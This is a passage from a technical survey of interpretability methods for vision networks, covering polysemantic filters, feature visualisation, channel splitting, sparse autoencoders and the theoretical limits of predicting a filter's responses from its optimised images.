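Any of the three causes could lead a researcher to label the photographs that activate a filter as "cat faces, cat legs, car fronts". Shi and colleagues write that a collection of such labels establishes "neither count nor geometry", meaning that the labels do not show whether the layer holds more features than filters or whether the features' directions overlap. As the triangle shows, rotating the features changes the labels without changing any of the overlaps. To establish superposition, a researcher would have to estimate the directions themselves and show that more features can be read back than the layer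 has dimensions.

The labels may not reflect anything special about the filter. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the strongest examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained units. That experiment used a language model, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions a similar 2013 finding for vision networks, where single units seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. People are good at finding a common theme in a handful of images, so finding one is weak evidence about how a network stores its features.

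Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. The essay includes a guess that superposition accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe, with the caveat that it has no concrete demonstration of the other causes in real models. It also describes possibilities outside the table, such as features that a network does not represent as directions.

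### The relevance-vector criterion

Counting polysemantic filters requires a rule that a program can apply. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on which channels in the previous layer contribute to a channel's response. These should be the same for two classes of image if the channel detects the same thing in both, and different if it detects something different in each.

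They applied the rule to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

1. For each training image, the program estimates how much each channel contributes to the score of the correct class, as a share of the layer's total contribution. The estimate multiplies the channel's output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output.
2. A channel is relevant to a class if its share is above 3% for more than 75% of the class's images. Channels that are relevant to at least two classes become candidates.
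3. For each candidate $c$ and each of its classes $t$, the program computes a relevance vector, with one entry for each channel $i$ in the previous layer:

$$v_i(t) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x\in X_t}\ \sum_{p}\ a_i(x,p)\,\frac{\partial \sum_q a_c(x,q)}{\partial a_i(x,p)}.$$

4. The channel is polysemantic for classes $t_1$ and $t_2$ if

$$\cos\big(v(t_1),\,v(t_2)\big) < 0.5.$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images in class $t$, and $a(x,p)$ is a channel's output at position $p$ for image $x$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors have the same proportions and 0 if no entry is nonzero in both. In an invented example with three channels in the previous layer, two breeds of dog have relevance vectors of (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). Their cosine is 0.94, so the channel counts as a general dog detector. If the vectors were (4, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 4), the cosine would be 0.29 and the channel would count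 as polysemantic.

Hesse and colleagues discuss channel 1660 in most detail. It is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its cosine is 0.47, just below the threshold of 0.5. They chose all three of their thresholds by hand. They checked the 0.5 threshold against WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and found that almost all pairs of classes below it were far apart in meaning. This suggests that the criterion seldom flags closely related classes, but it is not evidence that the criterion finds most polysemantic channels.

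The criterion probably misses many polysemantic channels. The layer has 2,048 channels, so a share of 3% is about 60 times the average, and a channel that contributes modestly to many classes never becomes a candidate. The criterion also depends on class labels, so it can't separate cat faces from cat legs if both appear in the same photographs, and it can't account for a concept that doesn't correspond to any class. And if an earlier channel responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, a later channel that passes on its output will have almost the same relevance vector for both classes, so its cosine will be close to 1 even though it is just as polysemantic.

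The definition could also wrongly count a channel as polysemantic when it responds to a single concept with two very different appearances, because such a channel would probably draw on different earlier channels for each. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers one specific kind of polysemanticity, and they use it mainly to choose channels to split in two.

### The Polysemanticity Index

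Gupta and Kumar (2025) start from the photographs instead, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. For each channel in the last two stages of a ResNet-50 (layer3 and layer4), they collected the 50 patches from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, that activated it most. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, turned each patch into a list of 512 numbers, so that patches with similar content got similar lists. A program then sorted the patches into two to five groups and calculated three scores.

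- $S$ measures how cleanly the groups separate. For each patch, the program takes the average distance $a$ to the other patches in its group and the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group, then computes $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$.
- $Q$ measures how well the groups match the class labels of the images. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two are unrelated.
- $D$ measures how clearly CLIP can name each group. It is the difference in similarity between the best and the second-best description, out of 1,602.

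Each score can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar recalculated each one 20 times on randomised data. They expressed the real score as a number of standard deviations $z$ above the average of the randomised scores, then converted $z$ to a value between 0 and 1 with the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The index is the product of the three values. It is 0.5³, or 0.125, for a channel at chance level on all three scores, and 0.68 for a channel two standard deviations above chance on all three.

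They tested whether the index separates real channels from randomised ones. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen randomised one:

| Score | Randomised data | layer4 | layer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Rotated lists | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| $Q$ | Shuffled group labels | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| $D$ | Unrelated or shuffled descriptions | 0.874 | 0.820 |
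| Full index | All three | 0.987 | 0.940 |

One sentence in the paper gives 0.599 for the full index in layer4, which is presumably a mistake, since the table and the introduction both give about 0.99.

The perfect result for $S$ is harder to explain. Rotating all the lists together leaves every distance between patches unchanged, as Gupta and Kumar mention, so the groups should separate as well as before, apart from small differences in how the grouping program starts. A comparison with rotated data therefore can't show whether the groups are real. Either the description of the procedure is wrong or the result reflects something other than polysemanticity.

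Even a high AUROC would show only that the strongest patches have some structure. The patches for a channel that responds to dogs may fall into two breeds with different labels and clear names, and $D$ does not check whether the names of the groups are unrelated. This also casts doubt on the finding that channels in layer4 are more polysemantic than those in layer3. The median channel in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the channels in layer3, but later layers respond to larger and more recognisable things, which fit class labels and descriptions better. The paper's examples of high-scoring layer4 channels include ones for dog faces, car wheels and bird wings, which sound like single concepts. Channel 1680 is a more convincing example, since its patches split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage or textured backgrounds.

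Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels in layer4 by replacing the image patch that most activated each channel with other patches. Another patch from the same group raised the response by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range. A patch from the channel's other group lowered it significantly. They interpret this as evidence that the groups are real causes of the response. But a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to both of its groups, so the drop needs an explanation before the test can count as support for polysemanticity.

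The ranking of channels is also unstable. The rankings from 50 and 40 patches had a rank correlation of only 0.42, although most of the patches were the same, and with 10 patches it fell to 0.21. Replacing the part of CLIP that processes text gave values of $D$ that had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old ones. The index may help find channels that deserve a closer look, but its ranking is too unstable to show whether a particular channel is polysemantic.

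### How the count depends on the definition

Neither study reports what share of channels is polysemantic, and the share would depend heavily on how polysemanticity is defined and measured. With a threshold of 0.45 instead of 0.5, Hesse and colleagues' main example would no longer count as polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar's program always forms at least two groups, so it can't find that a channel has only one. The InceptionV1 unit has three features if you count visual forms, two if you count unrelated concepts, and perhaps one if you accept sleekness as a concept.

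Defining "unrelated" is also a problem in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity in these models are confounded when the inputs for different concepts share a word. A unit that responds to both senses of "bank" may be responding to the word itself. The visual counterpart would be two unrelated objects with a similar texture or outline. A filter that responds to that texture counts as polysemantic or as an ordinary texture detector depending on whether the observer lists objects or textures.

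Some counts of polysemantic units also include units that are just hard to describe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a project in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 units in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a unit's responses. The other units may respond to several features, to one unfamiliar feature, or in no clear pattern.

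The number of photographs inspected also matters. Suppose 10% of the photographs that activate a filter most strongly show a second concept. If the nine a researcher inspects were a random draw from this group, there would be a 39% chance that none showed the second concept, and the filter would seem to respond to a single feature. With 50 photographs, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Inspecting more of the strongest photographs may not reveal a second concept that produces only moderate responses, which Gupta and Kumar name as a limitation of their index.

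## What one picture shows of a filter with several features

When a filter responds to several features, a single optimised image may blend them into something no photograph contains, or show one feature and leave out the rest. Hesse and colleagues name both as obstacles to visualising polysemantic channels. Multifaceted units have the same problem, because the search maximises a response regardless of whether its causes are related.

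### Blending and omission

Suppose a unit responds to two features. Their strengths in an image are $z_1$ and $z_2$, neither of which can be negative, and the unit's response is

$$a = z_1 + 0.9\,z_2.$$

Each photograph contains exactly one of the two features, at strength 1, so the unit responds with 1 to some photographs and 0.9 to others. The search can combine the features, and the result depends on how much of each fits into one image.

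If the features are unrelated patterns that overlap in the image, and the search limits the total contrast, the constraint is $z_1^2 + z_2^2 \le 1$. The best image is about (0.74, 0.67), with a response of 1.35. This response is higher than any photograph produces, but no photograph contains this blend of the two features.

Suppose instead that the features cannot overlap and the program maximises the average over the response map. One feature can then gain area only if the other loses it, so the constraint is $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$. The best image is (1, 0), with a response of 1. The second feature is absent from this image, although the unit responds to it almost as strongly, and would be absent even if its weight were 0.99 instead of 0.9.

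A blend also doesn't show whether the unit responds to either feature alone or needs both. With a bias of −1, the unit would output zero unless a photograph contained both features. The bias doesn't affect a search on the pre-activation, so the search would end at the same blend.

### Several random starts

The simplest remedy is to run the search from several random images and compare the results. This can reveal a second feature only if the activation has more than one local maximum. Under either constraint above it has only one, so every start leads to the same picture.

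Suppose, however, that mixing the features weakens both, so that $\sqrt{z_1} + \sqrt{z_2}$ cannot exceed 1. An equal mixture then has each feature at a strength of only 0.25 and produces a response of 0.475. The pure images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are now separate peaks. If the starts are spread evenly over $\sqrt{z_1}$, about 53% of them lead to the first feature and 47% to the second, and ten starts almost always find both. But if only 5% of starts led to the second feature, all ten starts would miss it 60% of the time.

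The agreement between random starts that Erhan and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that their units had only one feature each.

### The diversity term

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimise several images for the same unit at once and reward them for being different.

1. For each image $x$, the program computes how strongly every pair of filters $i$ and $j$ in a layer responds at the same positions. The results form a table called the Gram matrix, which artists' style-transfer programs also use:

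$$G_{ij}(x) = \sum_p a_i(x,p)\,a_j(x,p).$$

2. It compares the Gram matrices of all pairs of images and adds the following diversity term to the objective:

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n\ne m} \frac{\langle G(x_m),\,G(x_n)\rangle}{\|G(x_m)\|\;\|G(x_n)\|}.$$

3. It changes all the images together to increase their responses and the diversity term.

Because the Gram matrix adds up over positions, the program gains little by moving the same pattern to another part of the image.

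Suppose the layer in the two-feature example with limited contrast has two filters that output $z_1$ and $z_2$ at a single position. Without the diversity term, two images end at the same blend, (0.74, 0.67). Adding the term with a weight of 1 separates the features almost completely. The images then end at about (1.00, 0.06) and (0.16, 0.99), each with a response of 1.05.

It can also produce differences unrelated to the unit. If the unit responds only to $z_1$, one image ends at (1, 0) and the other at (0.25, 0.97). The second image consists mostly of a pattern that the unit ignores, and the unit's response to it is only 0.25, so the response to each image is worth checking separately. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the term can cause unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, to appear.

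One of their examples shows how the term can correct a hasty interpretation. The ordinary image for a unit in GoogLeNet shows two eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mainly to fur. The photographs that activate it broadly support this and include a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another unit, similar to the cat-and-car unit described earlier, the diverse images show cats, foxes and cars.

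The term only requires the images to differ, so it does not divide features the way a person would. For a unit that responds to balls, for example, a viewer might want separate images of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. The user also has to choose the number of images and the weight of the term. Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the benefits of its different forms well.

### Multifaceted feature visualisation

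Nguyen and colleagues suspected that ordinary searches mix facets because nothing specifies which one to draw, so different parts of the image may turn into fragments of different facets. Their method starts each search from photographs of a single facet.

1. The program collects images for the unit. For an output unit, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 validation images or patches that activate it most.
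2. It runs each image through the network and records the outputs of a layer near the end, or of the unit's own layer if the unit is hidden.
3. It reduces these outputs to 50 numbers and then to two, using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
4. It sorts the points on the map into ten groups.
5. For each group, it averages the 15 images closest to the centre.
6. It runs activation maximisation from each average.

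For the output unit "bell pepper", the images include red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. For "movie theater", some images show rows of seats and others show the front of the building. The colours are more natural than in earlier optimised images.

To test whether a start averaged from several photographs produces a blend, Nguyen and colleagues mixed two photographs from different groups in a series of proportions and started a search from each mixture. The search usually ended at one facet or the other, as in the example with two peaks. But searches that began with a stuffed or cut-open pepper seemed to end at a whole pepper. Whole peppers may be easier for the search to reach because they are more common in the training photographs, or the network may never have associated the stuffing with the class, in which case the missing facet would correctly reflect what the network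 had learned.

The method worked less well for hidden units in the fully connected layers. One such unit responds to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Even when the search started from an average of faces or cars, it produced something like a turtle with goggles. For another unit, searches starting from a photocopier and from a truck both produced "a yellow dog". The method changes only the starting image, so if the objective has one dominant peak, the other features remain hidden.

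A method that highlights the most influential parts of an image highlighted round, goggle-like shapes in all four optimised images for the turtle unit. In photographs, it also highlighted human heads and car wheels. The unit may therefore respond to unrelated things or to a detail they share, and Nguyen and colleagues could not determine which. VITAL can also make a separate image for each concept if the user groups the reference patches first.

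### Splitting a channel in two

These remedies all change the search but still visualise a single unit. Another approach is to visualise a combination of filters, which is a direction in the space of the layer's outputs. For example, Olah and colleagues maximised the sum of a unit for black-and-white images and a unit for mosaics, and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. If a feature lies along a direction that involves several filters, a picture of that direction should show the feature with less of the other features mixed in. But in 2017 Olah and colleagues had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

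Hesse and colleagues create new units by dividing up a polysemantic channel's incoming weights. They decide how to divide the weights by comparing the channel's relevance vectors for two classes, A and B.

1. The program inserts a new layer before the one that contains the channel. The new layer has three copies of the channel, and the other channels pass through unchanged.
2. In the copy for class A, the program sets a weight to zero if the earlier channel matters clearly more for class B. It does the reverse in the copy for class B. A factor, which the program chooses automatically, determines how large the difference must be.
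3. In the third copy, called the residual channel, it keeps only the weights that belong to neither class in particular.
4. It adds the first two copies and subtracts the residual to recover the original channel.

The subtraction is necessary because both class copies contain the shared weights. Take the invented relevance vectors (4, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 4) from the previous section, for a channel with no bias. The first of the three earlier channels belongs to class A, the last belongs to class B and the middle one is shared. For images whose contributions equal these vectors, the responses are:

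| Image | Original channel | Copy for A | Copy for B | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Class B | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In each row, the two class copies minus the residual equal the original.

A real example is channel 1660 of ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Before the split, its optimised image, made with MACO, blends parts of clocks with cauliflower patterns. After the split, the images for the two copies show the concepts more separately, but the clock image still contains faint traces of cauliflower. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the weights the copies share may be responsible.

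They then measured the responses of all the channels that met their criterion in the same layer, using validation images that had played no part in the split. The results are averages, as a percentage of the original channel's response:

| Images | Copy for concept 1 | Copy for concept 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each copy therefore responds to its own class and hardly at all, or negatively, to the other. This is good evidence that the split generalises to new photographs of the same two classes. It is weaker evidence about other images, and the measurement excludes images in which the channel contributed little to the class score. If the copies reproduced the original exactly, each row of averages would total 100%, but the rows total 105% and 104%. Hesse and colleagues don't explain the difference.

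The method needs class labels and divides a channel between only two concepts at a time. The residual averaged close to zero for these images, so Hesse and colleagues argue that it doesn't necessarily need explaining.

### DUNE

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), short for "disentangling units with no error", removes the need for labels and for a residual. It divides a unit into subunits and chooses how many based on the data.

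1. The program finds the positions, across a large collection of images, at which the unit responds most strongly.
2. For each position, it computes a contribution vector, which lists how much each unit in the previous layer added to the pre-activation. If the incoming weights are $w$ and the previous layer's outputs are $q$, the entries are $w_j q_j$. It scales the vector to length one so that only the proportions matter.
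3. It groups similar vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that determines the number of groups itself and can leave ambiguous points out. If it finds a single group, it does not divide the unit.
4. It creates one subunit for each group. If an incoming weight matters clearly more to one or several groups, it divides the weight equally among their subunits. Otherwise, it divides the weight equally among all the subunits.
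5. It divides the bias as well, then adds the subunits together to recover the original pre-activation.

With $K$ subunits, the weights satisfy

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} w_j^{(c)} = w_j \quad\text{for every } j,$$

so the sum is exact for every possible input. In the example above, each of the two subunits would get half of the shared weight. They would respond with 4.5 and 0.5 to the image of class A, and with 1.5 and 4.5 to the image of class B. These add up to 5 and 6, as before.

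Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a vision transformer. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the 768 units in a layer (88%). Not all of these are necessarily polysemantic, because DUNE may also split multifaceted units. Their examples range from a unit that DUNE left whole to one that it split into eight.

The exact sum guarantees that the network behaves as before, but it doesn't guarantee that the subunits are meaningful, because a random division of the weights would also add up exactly. Bağcı and colleagues tried random divisions, which produced substantially less coherent units.

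Subunits can also have negative outputs, which complicates activation maximisation. An image might drive one subunit to 5 and another to −5, so that the original unit doesn't respond. Anyone who visualises a subunit should therefore run the image through the original unit too. Bağcı and colleagues illustrate their subunits with photographs instead of optimised images. Their method so far covers only linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions, so it doesn't apply to the 3 × 3 filters in many convolutional networks. Because it treats each unit separately, it may also produce several subunits for the same concept.

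### Sparse autoencoders

Dividing up one filter at a time does not suit a feature that is spread over many filters. A sparse autoencoder instead takes the outputs of all the filters at one position, or their averages over the whole image, and rewrites them as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. If $v$ contains the filters' outputs, the autoencoder computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(v-b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat v = W_d\,h + b.$$

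During training, it learns weights and biases that make the reconstruction $\hat v$ close to $v$ while few entries of $h$ are active. One version penalises the sum of the entries of $h$. Another, called TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. The network under study does not change.

In the triangle from the previous section, three features share two filters. An autoencoder with three units could learn the three feature directions as its weights. Each unit would then respond to one feature if the features appeared separately. To visualise a unit, the program connects the autoencoder to the network and passes the gradient back through both to the pixels.

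*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this with a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. The autoencoder received the averages of the last convolutional layer's maps. For a unit that Flovik labelled "golf ball", the search began with noise, then produced round shapes, and ended with objects that had a golf ball's dimpled texture. Another unit responds to both churches and petrol pumps. The photographs that activate it most strongly all contain tower-like structures, which suggests that it detects one shared feature rather than two unrelated concepts. When Flovik changed the network's final weights to suppress this unit's influence, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches. Flovik interprets this to mean that the network needs the tower feature to recognise some older, column-shaped pumps but has other ways to recognise a church.

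*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* applies the same approach to a convolutional network trained on microscope images of neurons. Some of the network's filters responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different cell structures, while units in the autoencoder responded to more specific structures. The optimised images for these units showed recognisable patterns, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. But the autoencoder chosen for this analysis used a strong sparsity penalty, and its reconstruction left 72% of the variation in the filters' outputs unexplained. Even a clear image of one of its units gives no information about that unexplained variation.

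DUNE avoids this loss. Bağcı and colleagues compared it with several sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, giving the autoencoders eight times as many units as the original layer. Coherence measures the similarity among the 100 images that most activate a unit. Predictability measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's response to a wide range of images. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the original outputs each method reproduces, and how accurately the model classifies images using the reproduced outputs.

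| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Variation reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

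DUNE scores slightly higher than the best autoencoder on predictability and leads by more on coherence, but the coherence score compares images using the original layer's own outputs, which may favour some methods. Bağcı and colleagues found that units built directly from averages of those outputs scored even higher on coherence but much worse on predictability. When three other AI models compared sets of top images, they picked the units from Semi-NMF, a different way of decomposing the layer, over those from DUNE, although Semi-NMF reproduced only 57% of the variation.

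The JumpReLU autoencoder's units were less coherent than the original units, which suggests that its settings did not suit the task. Bağcı and colleagues tuned and trained the autoencoders themselves, choosing settings to balance reconstruction and sparsity. Other settings could give different results, so the comparison is encouraging for DUNE but doesn't settle which method is better for convolutional networks.

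Autoencoders also find somewhat different directions each time they are trained. Three runs of the TopK version on the same data, starting from different random weights, produced directions with an average similarity of 81% when matched as closely as possible. For another version, BatchTopK, the figure was 59%. A vivid picture of a unit may therefore show a direction that another run would not find.

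### Dead units in sparse autoencoders

DUNE builds its subunits from images that activate the original unit. A sparse autoencoder usually starts from random weights, and many of its units may never respond to anything. Like dead filters, these units get no gradient from the ordinary loss.

Recent counts vary widely:

| Source | Input | Units | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Resolving superposition* | Neuron images | 1,024 | 3 (0.3%) |
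| Same | Same | 2,048 | 13 (0.6%) |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 126 (3.1%) |
| Same | Same | 8,192 | 4,459 (54%) |
| *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) | Medical text | 9,216 | 2,713 (29%) |
| Same, with an auxiliary loss | Same | 9,216 | 38 (0.4%) |

The four autoencoders for neuron images had the same sparsity penalty. Doubling the units from 4,096 to 8,192 reduced the number of live units from 3,970 to 3,733. The larger autoencoder still reconstructed the layer better, leaving 30% of the variation unexplained instead of 40%, but it used more units at a time.

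In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on language, vision, protein and genetic models. The share of dead units ranged from under 5% to over 95%. They could train autoencoders without dead units for all their language models, but for many of the vision models, even the best settings left most units dead.

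They trace much of this to outputs that are large but nearly constant. If $\mu$ is the average of the layer's outputs, and the autoencoder's biases start at zero, the pre-activation of a unit with weights $w$ is

$$w\cdot v = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(v-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one of the layer's outputs is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of −0.01 on the constant output shifts the pre-activation by −10, and normal variation in the other outputs is too small to offset that. A weight of +0.01 makes the unit respond to every input. The units in Norton's Pong agents died for a similar reason.

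Let $\gamma$ be the size of the average relative to the size of the variation, $\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$. Simon and colleagues derive the probability that the ReLU keeps a unit at zero for all of 100,000 inputs at the start of training:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.001% for $\gamma = 1$, 20% for $\gamma = 5$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$, and it can't exceed 50%. In a TopK autoencoder, many more units can be dead because their positive pre-activations never rank among the $k$ highest. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of units that the ReLU kept at zero, and 0.89 with the share that never ranked high enough.

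An auxiliary loss can revive dead units by training them to reconstruct what the live units miss. This produced the drop from 2,713 to 38 dead units in *Explanations that Transfer*, although the 38 is an average of only three runs and has a wide margin of error. In the worst cases Simon and colleagues examined, such a loss still left more than 75% of units dead. Subtracting the average from the layer's outputs before training was more effective. For AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure, this reduced the dead units at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

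A constant offset is unlikely to explain the 4,459 dead units for neuron images, because the researchers had already subtracted the average of each batch. Most of the variation may instead lie along a few directions, a cause that Simon and colleagues describe and that subtracting the average doesn't remove. The layer may also have fewer features than the autoencoder has units.

As with filters, a vivid picture does not show that one of these units is alive. In a TopK autoencoder, a unit can have a positive pre-activation on its optimised image and still output zero, because the autoencoder sets a unit's output to zero when $k$ other units have higher values.

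Dead units may also bring back the mixing that the autoencoder was meant to remove. If 70% of an autoencoder's 32,000 units are dead, only about 9,600 are left to represent the layer's features. If the layer has more features than that, some live units may have to represent several, and their optimised images can again blend features or leave one out.

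## Whether a picture lets anyone predict a filter's responses

A picture that blends two features or leaves one out may still be useful if it helps people predict how the filter will respond to a new image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines a measure of this called explanation utility, which is the share of predictions people get right after seeing an explanation minus the share they get right without one. The subtraction accounts for the correct guesses people often make without any help. If viewers are right 80% of the time with a picture and 70% without it, the utility is 0.1. A picture hardly explains a filter if nobody can predict anything from it, though the survey also lists other tests, such as whether an explanation helps people repair a network's errors.

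### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues ask what a perfect search would reveal. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives a response between 0 and 1 for every image, where an image is a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The search finds both extremes, so the user knows four things:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max}).$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule that uses the images with the weakest and strongest responses, and the values of those two responses, to predict the filter's response to every image. The rule could be a formula or a person's judgement.

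Proposition 1 states that there is a decoder $D$ such that, for every $f$,

$$\sup_x \big|f(x) - D(\Phi(f))(x)\big| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The left side is the largest error over all images. The decoder always predicts the midpoint between the two responses, without using the two images, so it is never wrong by more than half the range.

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all functions, or only those that a neural network can compute. For every decoder $D$ and every $f$ in $\mathcal{G}$, there is an $f'$ in $\mathcal{G}$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

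$$\sup_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Whatever method someone uses to predict a unit's responses from its pictures, another unit could have the same pictures and the same extreme responses, yet differ from the prediction by at least half the response range on some image.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, which is to say whether a response is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Write $m$ for the midpoint, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For every $D$ and every $f$ in $\mathcal{G}$ that is not constant, there is again an $f'$ in $\mathcal{G}$ with the same extremes, and

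$$\sup_x \Big|\mathbf{1}[f'(x)>m] - \mathbf{1}[D(\Phi(f'))(x)>m]\Big| = 1.$$

So there is at least one image for which the decoder picks the wrong side.

Filters that respond very differently to other images can have the same optimised image and the same maximum response. Three functions of a number $x$ between 0 and 1 illustrate this. All three rise from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, so a search for the maximum would return the same result for each. The first is a straight line. The second stays at 0 until $x=0.9$ and then climbs steeply. The third reaches 0.99 by $x=0.1$ and then rises slowly. At $x=0.5$ their values are 0.5, 0 and about 0.99. If these were filters, the second would respond only to near-perfect versions of its optimised image, and the third would respond to almost anything.

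A decoder receives the same information about all of them, so it has to make the same prediction for each. Whatever it predicts at $x=0.5$, it will be wrong by nearly 0.5 for either the second or the third function. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a similar pair, one that stays at the minimum until halfway and another that has reached the maximum by then.

### Which extra knowledge helps

Geirhos and colleagues considered several things a user might know about the function in advance. In the table, "no" means that for every function of that kind, except trivial ones such as constants, there is another function of the same kind that has the same extremes and for which the decoder is wrong.

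| What the user knows about the function | Can predict the response closely | Can predict which extreme it is closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it | No | No |
| The network has the lowest possible average error on some set of data | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards) | No | No |
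| Its steepness has a known limit | Not in general | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A convex function cannot rise above the straight line between its two extremes. This rules out the third function in the example and reduces the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter.

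A limit on steepness helps only if it is strict. In the example, a maximum slope of 1 allows only the straight line. With a maximum slope of 2, one function can still be at 0 when $x=0.5$ while another has already reached 1, so the limit does not help the user predict the response at that point.

The failure for linear functions is perhaps the most surprising, since a filter's pre-activation in the first layer is linear. Take two filters, P and Q, in the world of two-pixel images described earlier, where both pixels are equal in every natural image:

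$$P = 0.99\,x_1 - 0.01\,x_2 + 0.01, \qquad Q = 0.01\,x_1 - 0.99\,x_2 + 0.99.$$

| Image | Response of P | Response of Q |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the optimised image for both | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), the weakest image for both | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), a white natural image | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0), a black natural image | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Filter P responds to bright natural images and filter Q to dark ones, but their pictures are identical because each pixel is limited to values between 0 and 1. The search pushes a pixel all the way to 0 or 1 even if its weight is tiny, so the picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

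For a linear function, limiting the overall size of the image instead, as Erhan and colleagues first did, would solve this problem because the picture would then show the relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a penalty on the image could have the same effect. Constraints can therefore make a picture more informative as well as better looking, at least for a linear unit.

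### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems show that a decoder can fail, but not how often it does. It might fail less often in practice than they suggest, for several reasons.

An error on a single image is enough to satisfy the theorems, even if that image is static that nobody would ever show the network. Geirhos and colleagues say they measured the largest error for convenience, and that other measures would give the same results up to a constant factor. This isn't true of functions in general, since two functions can differ greatly at one point and hardly at all on average. But in the three-function example, the average error is large too. The second and third functions differ by about 0.9 on average, so any prediction has an average error of nearly 0.45 or more for at least one of them. Considering only natural images doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either, as filters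 P and Q show.

Another reason is that trained networks are not arbitrary functions. The table includes networks with the lowest possible average error, but the definition allows any dataset. The proof uses one in which every possible input is equally likely and the labels are random, with probabilities given by a function chosen to suit the proof. A network trained on photographs of dogs and lorries is a much narrower case, and the theorems don't determine how predictable its filters are.

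Geirhos and colleagues reply to this objection that their counterexamples are very simple functions from large families, not bizarre cases that training could never produce. They concede that such functions may be more or less likely depending on the training data. Finding out how likely would require knowing the distribution of networks that training produces on realistic data, which they leave as an open problem. Their reply is fair but limited, because a function's simplicity shows only that training could produce it.

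The theorems also give no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near those peaks, so a unit's top dataset examples guarantee no more than its optimised image does. Experiments are needed to show which of the two is more useful in practice.

### Choosing between two photographs

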